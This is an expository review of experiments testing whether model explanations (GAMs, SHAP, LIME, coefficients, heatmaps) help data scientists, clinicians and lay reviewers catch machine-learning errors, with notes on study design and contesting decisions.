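In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists at a technology company used one of two tools to explore an income model. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), the type of readable model that Caruana and colleagues applied to pneumonia. Five used SHAP on a model made of many decision trees.

The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average, 38, which created a spike in predicted income at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong there. Three noticed that two features held the same information, three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one noticed duplicate job categories. On average, each participant noticed one of the four faults, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion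 as noticing. One participant saw the spike at 38 and concluded that it "makes sense". Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts manipulated to make the least important features look the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave favourable ratings. GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, and with less mental effort, but were no less willing to deploy the model. Caruana was one of the researchers, so the team had some interest in GAMs doing well.

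Every participant in both studies used a tool, so we can't tell whether the tools helped, hindered or made no difference. The studies do show that many data scientists will accept a chart that should make them suspicious.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, included the missing control. They showed 796 online workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which would be more accurate. The better model had learned from New York listings and the worse one from Los Angeles listings, and the test used New York. Ridge and lasso are linear models, so the charts showed their own weights. A "placebo" group saw random numbers instead. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

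| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

The placebo group scored 60.2% on sparse data, although guessing should give 50%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the lower displayed error, which would have been right for six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones. On sparse data, SHAP scored about 20 points above the guessing rate but only about 9 above the placebo. Ridge regression did worse than random numbers on sparse data, although it had the highest score on dense data.

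Despite these results, explanations can still help with debugging. LIME's explanations led students to suspect that the model was using snow to tell huskies from wolves, and participants in the dog-breed trial noticed heatmaps that highlighted the wrong part of the picture. An engineer can then test her suspicion, but she may instead use the explanation to justify an odd pattern, as some of the data scientists did.

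### Overseers who are expected to catch errors

European law lets people demand human intervention in some automated decisions, but this protects them only if the reviewer notices the model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people notice such errors, using two unusual apartments. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

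Seeing the coefficients could have helped participants find the problem, since the large bonus for bathrooms was on the screen. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual apartment. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave nearly the same results.

Professionals may do better because they know the subject. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to judge whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

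In one study, clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety site. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning.

The explanations contained evidence of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A reviewer who understood the picture and thought about it should have become suspicious. This experiment is probably the strongest evidence here against relying on explanations to make human oversight work, because the participants were professionals working on a familiar kind of problem. But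 they worked from written cases and had no real patient to examine.

Explanations may also pull people towards a model's mistakes while improving their work overall. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, asked online workers to classify film reviews. Some saw three words highlighted by LIME, and others saw three words highlighted by a simpler method based on covariance, which measures how strongly words and outputs vary together. The workers did not see the model's outputs. The researchers measured over-reliance as

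I(person's answers; model's outputs) / I(person's answers; true labels)

where I is mutual information, as in Pando. They first divide both quantities by the average response time, but this cancels out. A ratio above 1 means that people's answers match the model more closely than the truth.

| Highlighting | Accuracy | Seconds per review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 8.9 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 81.7% | 7.2 | 0.96 |
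| Covariance | 84.5% | 6.7 | 1.22 |

The covariance method gave the best accuracy and the highest ratio. A company that wants reviews sorted quickly might reasonably choose it, but someone hiring an overseer to find the model's errors should hesitate to use it.

Other experiments found that explanations help users. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which domain experts did better with AI that provided heatmaps than with AI that gave no explanation. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, explanations of wrong predictions sometimes helped readers who had also been wrong reach the right answer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that explanations helped experts judge their own ability and delegate tasks to AI more effectively, though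 delegating is a different skill from checking a decision the AI has already made.

Haag (2025) combined studies in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* and found that AI with explanations improved people's performance on classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason. The type of explanation made little difference, whereas a study's risk of bias affected its result. In a 2026 meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, Haag still describes earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others negligible or negative effects.

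### People who contest decisions about themselves

Participants in these experiments predicted, reviewed or made decisions, but none was contesting a decision about themselves. We therefore can't infer from the results how well an explanation would help the refused applicant. He knows things about his life that no reviewer does, such as that he has paid off his car loan, but he may know nothing about models.

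In a direct test, researchers would give people a mix of justified and mistaken refusals, randomly show them the bank's record, a counterfactual, a list of reasons or no explanation, and count how many mistaken refusals they challenged. Researchers would also have to count challenges to justified refusals, because an explanation that made everyone appeal would lead people to challenge every mistake without helping them recognise any. Asking whether people found the decision fair would not be enough, since a false explanation could satisfy them.

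A reviewer who has already seen the model's recommendation and a convincing explanation may be slow to accept an applicant's objection. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people for their own price estimates before showing them the model. Those who saw the model's coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than people shown the coefficients in the first two experiments. This comparison between separate experiments is only suggestive, but a bank could try having reviewers assess an appeal before they see the model's recommendation.

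### Presentation, training and choice of task

The results partly support the view that confusing displays, untrained participants or unsuitable tasks caused the poor results, rather than the explanation methods themselves.

Presentation clearly matters. In the fourth apartment experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual, which almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. But it didn't make seeing them an advantage. The message also worked by drawing attention to the apartment, and a bank could flag unusual applications without explaining its model. A more attractive presentation can also backfire, as the dashboard and conversational assistant did.

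Training users may also help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found better results when people received feedback on outcomes, especially when they also received explanations. The studies differed in other ways too, so the feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

Feedback on ordinary cases may not prepare people for rare errors. Participants in the first apartment experiment saw the actual prices of ten practice apartments, but still overestimated the prices of unusual apartments. A bank can't provide complete feedback, since it has no outcomes for the people it refused. Instructions alone don't seem to be enough either. Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists a tutorial, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

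The choice of task can make explanations look better as well as worse. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was right, so anything that made participants follow the advice would have improved their accuracy. An experiment has to include wrong advice to support a claim about oversight.

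The reply is therefore a good reason not to conclude that explanations can never help overseers, but it doesn't justify assuming that a particular explanation will. The clinicians' results make testing explanations more urgent where a mistake could injure someone.

### Why rankings from different studies don't combine

The apparent benefit of an explanation can depend on the comparison group. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. Accuracy with heatmaps was therefore 6 points higher than without AI, but only 0.8 points higher than with predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. An explanation method tested only against unaided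 people could thus seem more helpful than a better method tested against AI without explanations.

Studies also measure different outcomes. The same review reports an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Hase and Bansal tested a kind of counterfactual explanation, edits to the input that change the output, and it did not clearly improve people's predictions of the model's output. Both results can be true, since people may like an explanation that doesn't help them predict what the model will do.

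Which method scores higher can depend on the data, even with the same outcome and comparison group. SHAP scored much higher than ridge regression on sparse Airbnb data and slightly lower on dense data. Averaging such results might make the two methods look similar, because the differences go in opposite directions. Haag's finding that the type of explanation makes little difference could partly reflect such averaging. A bank choosing between two methods would learn more by trying both with its own loan officers on real applications, including some the model is known to have gotten wrong.
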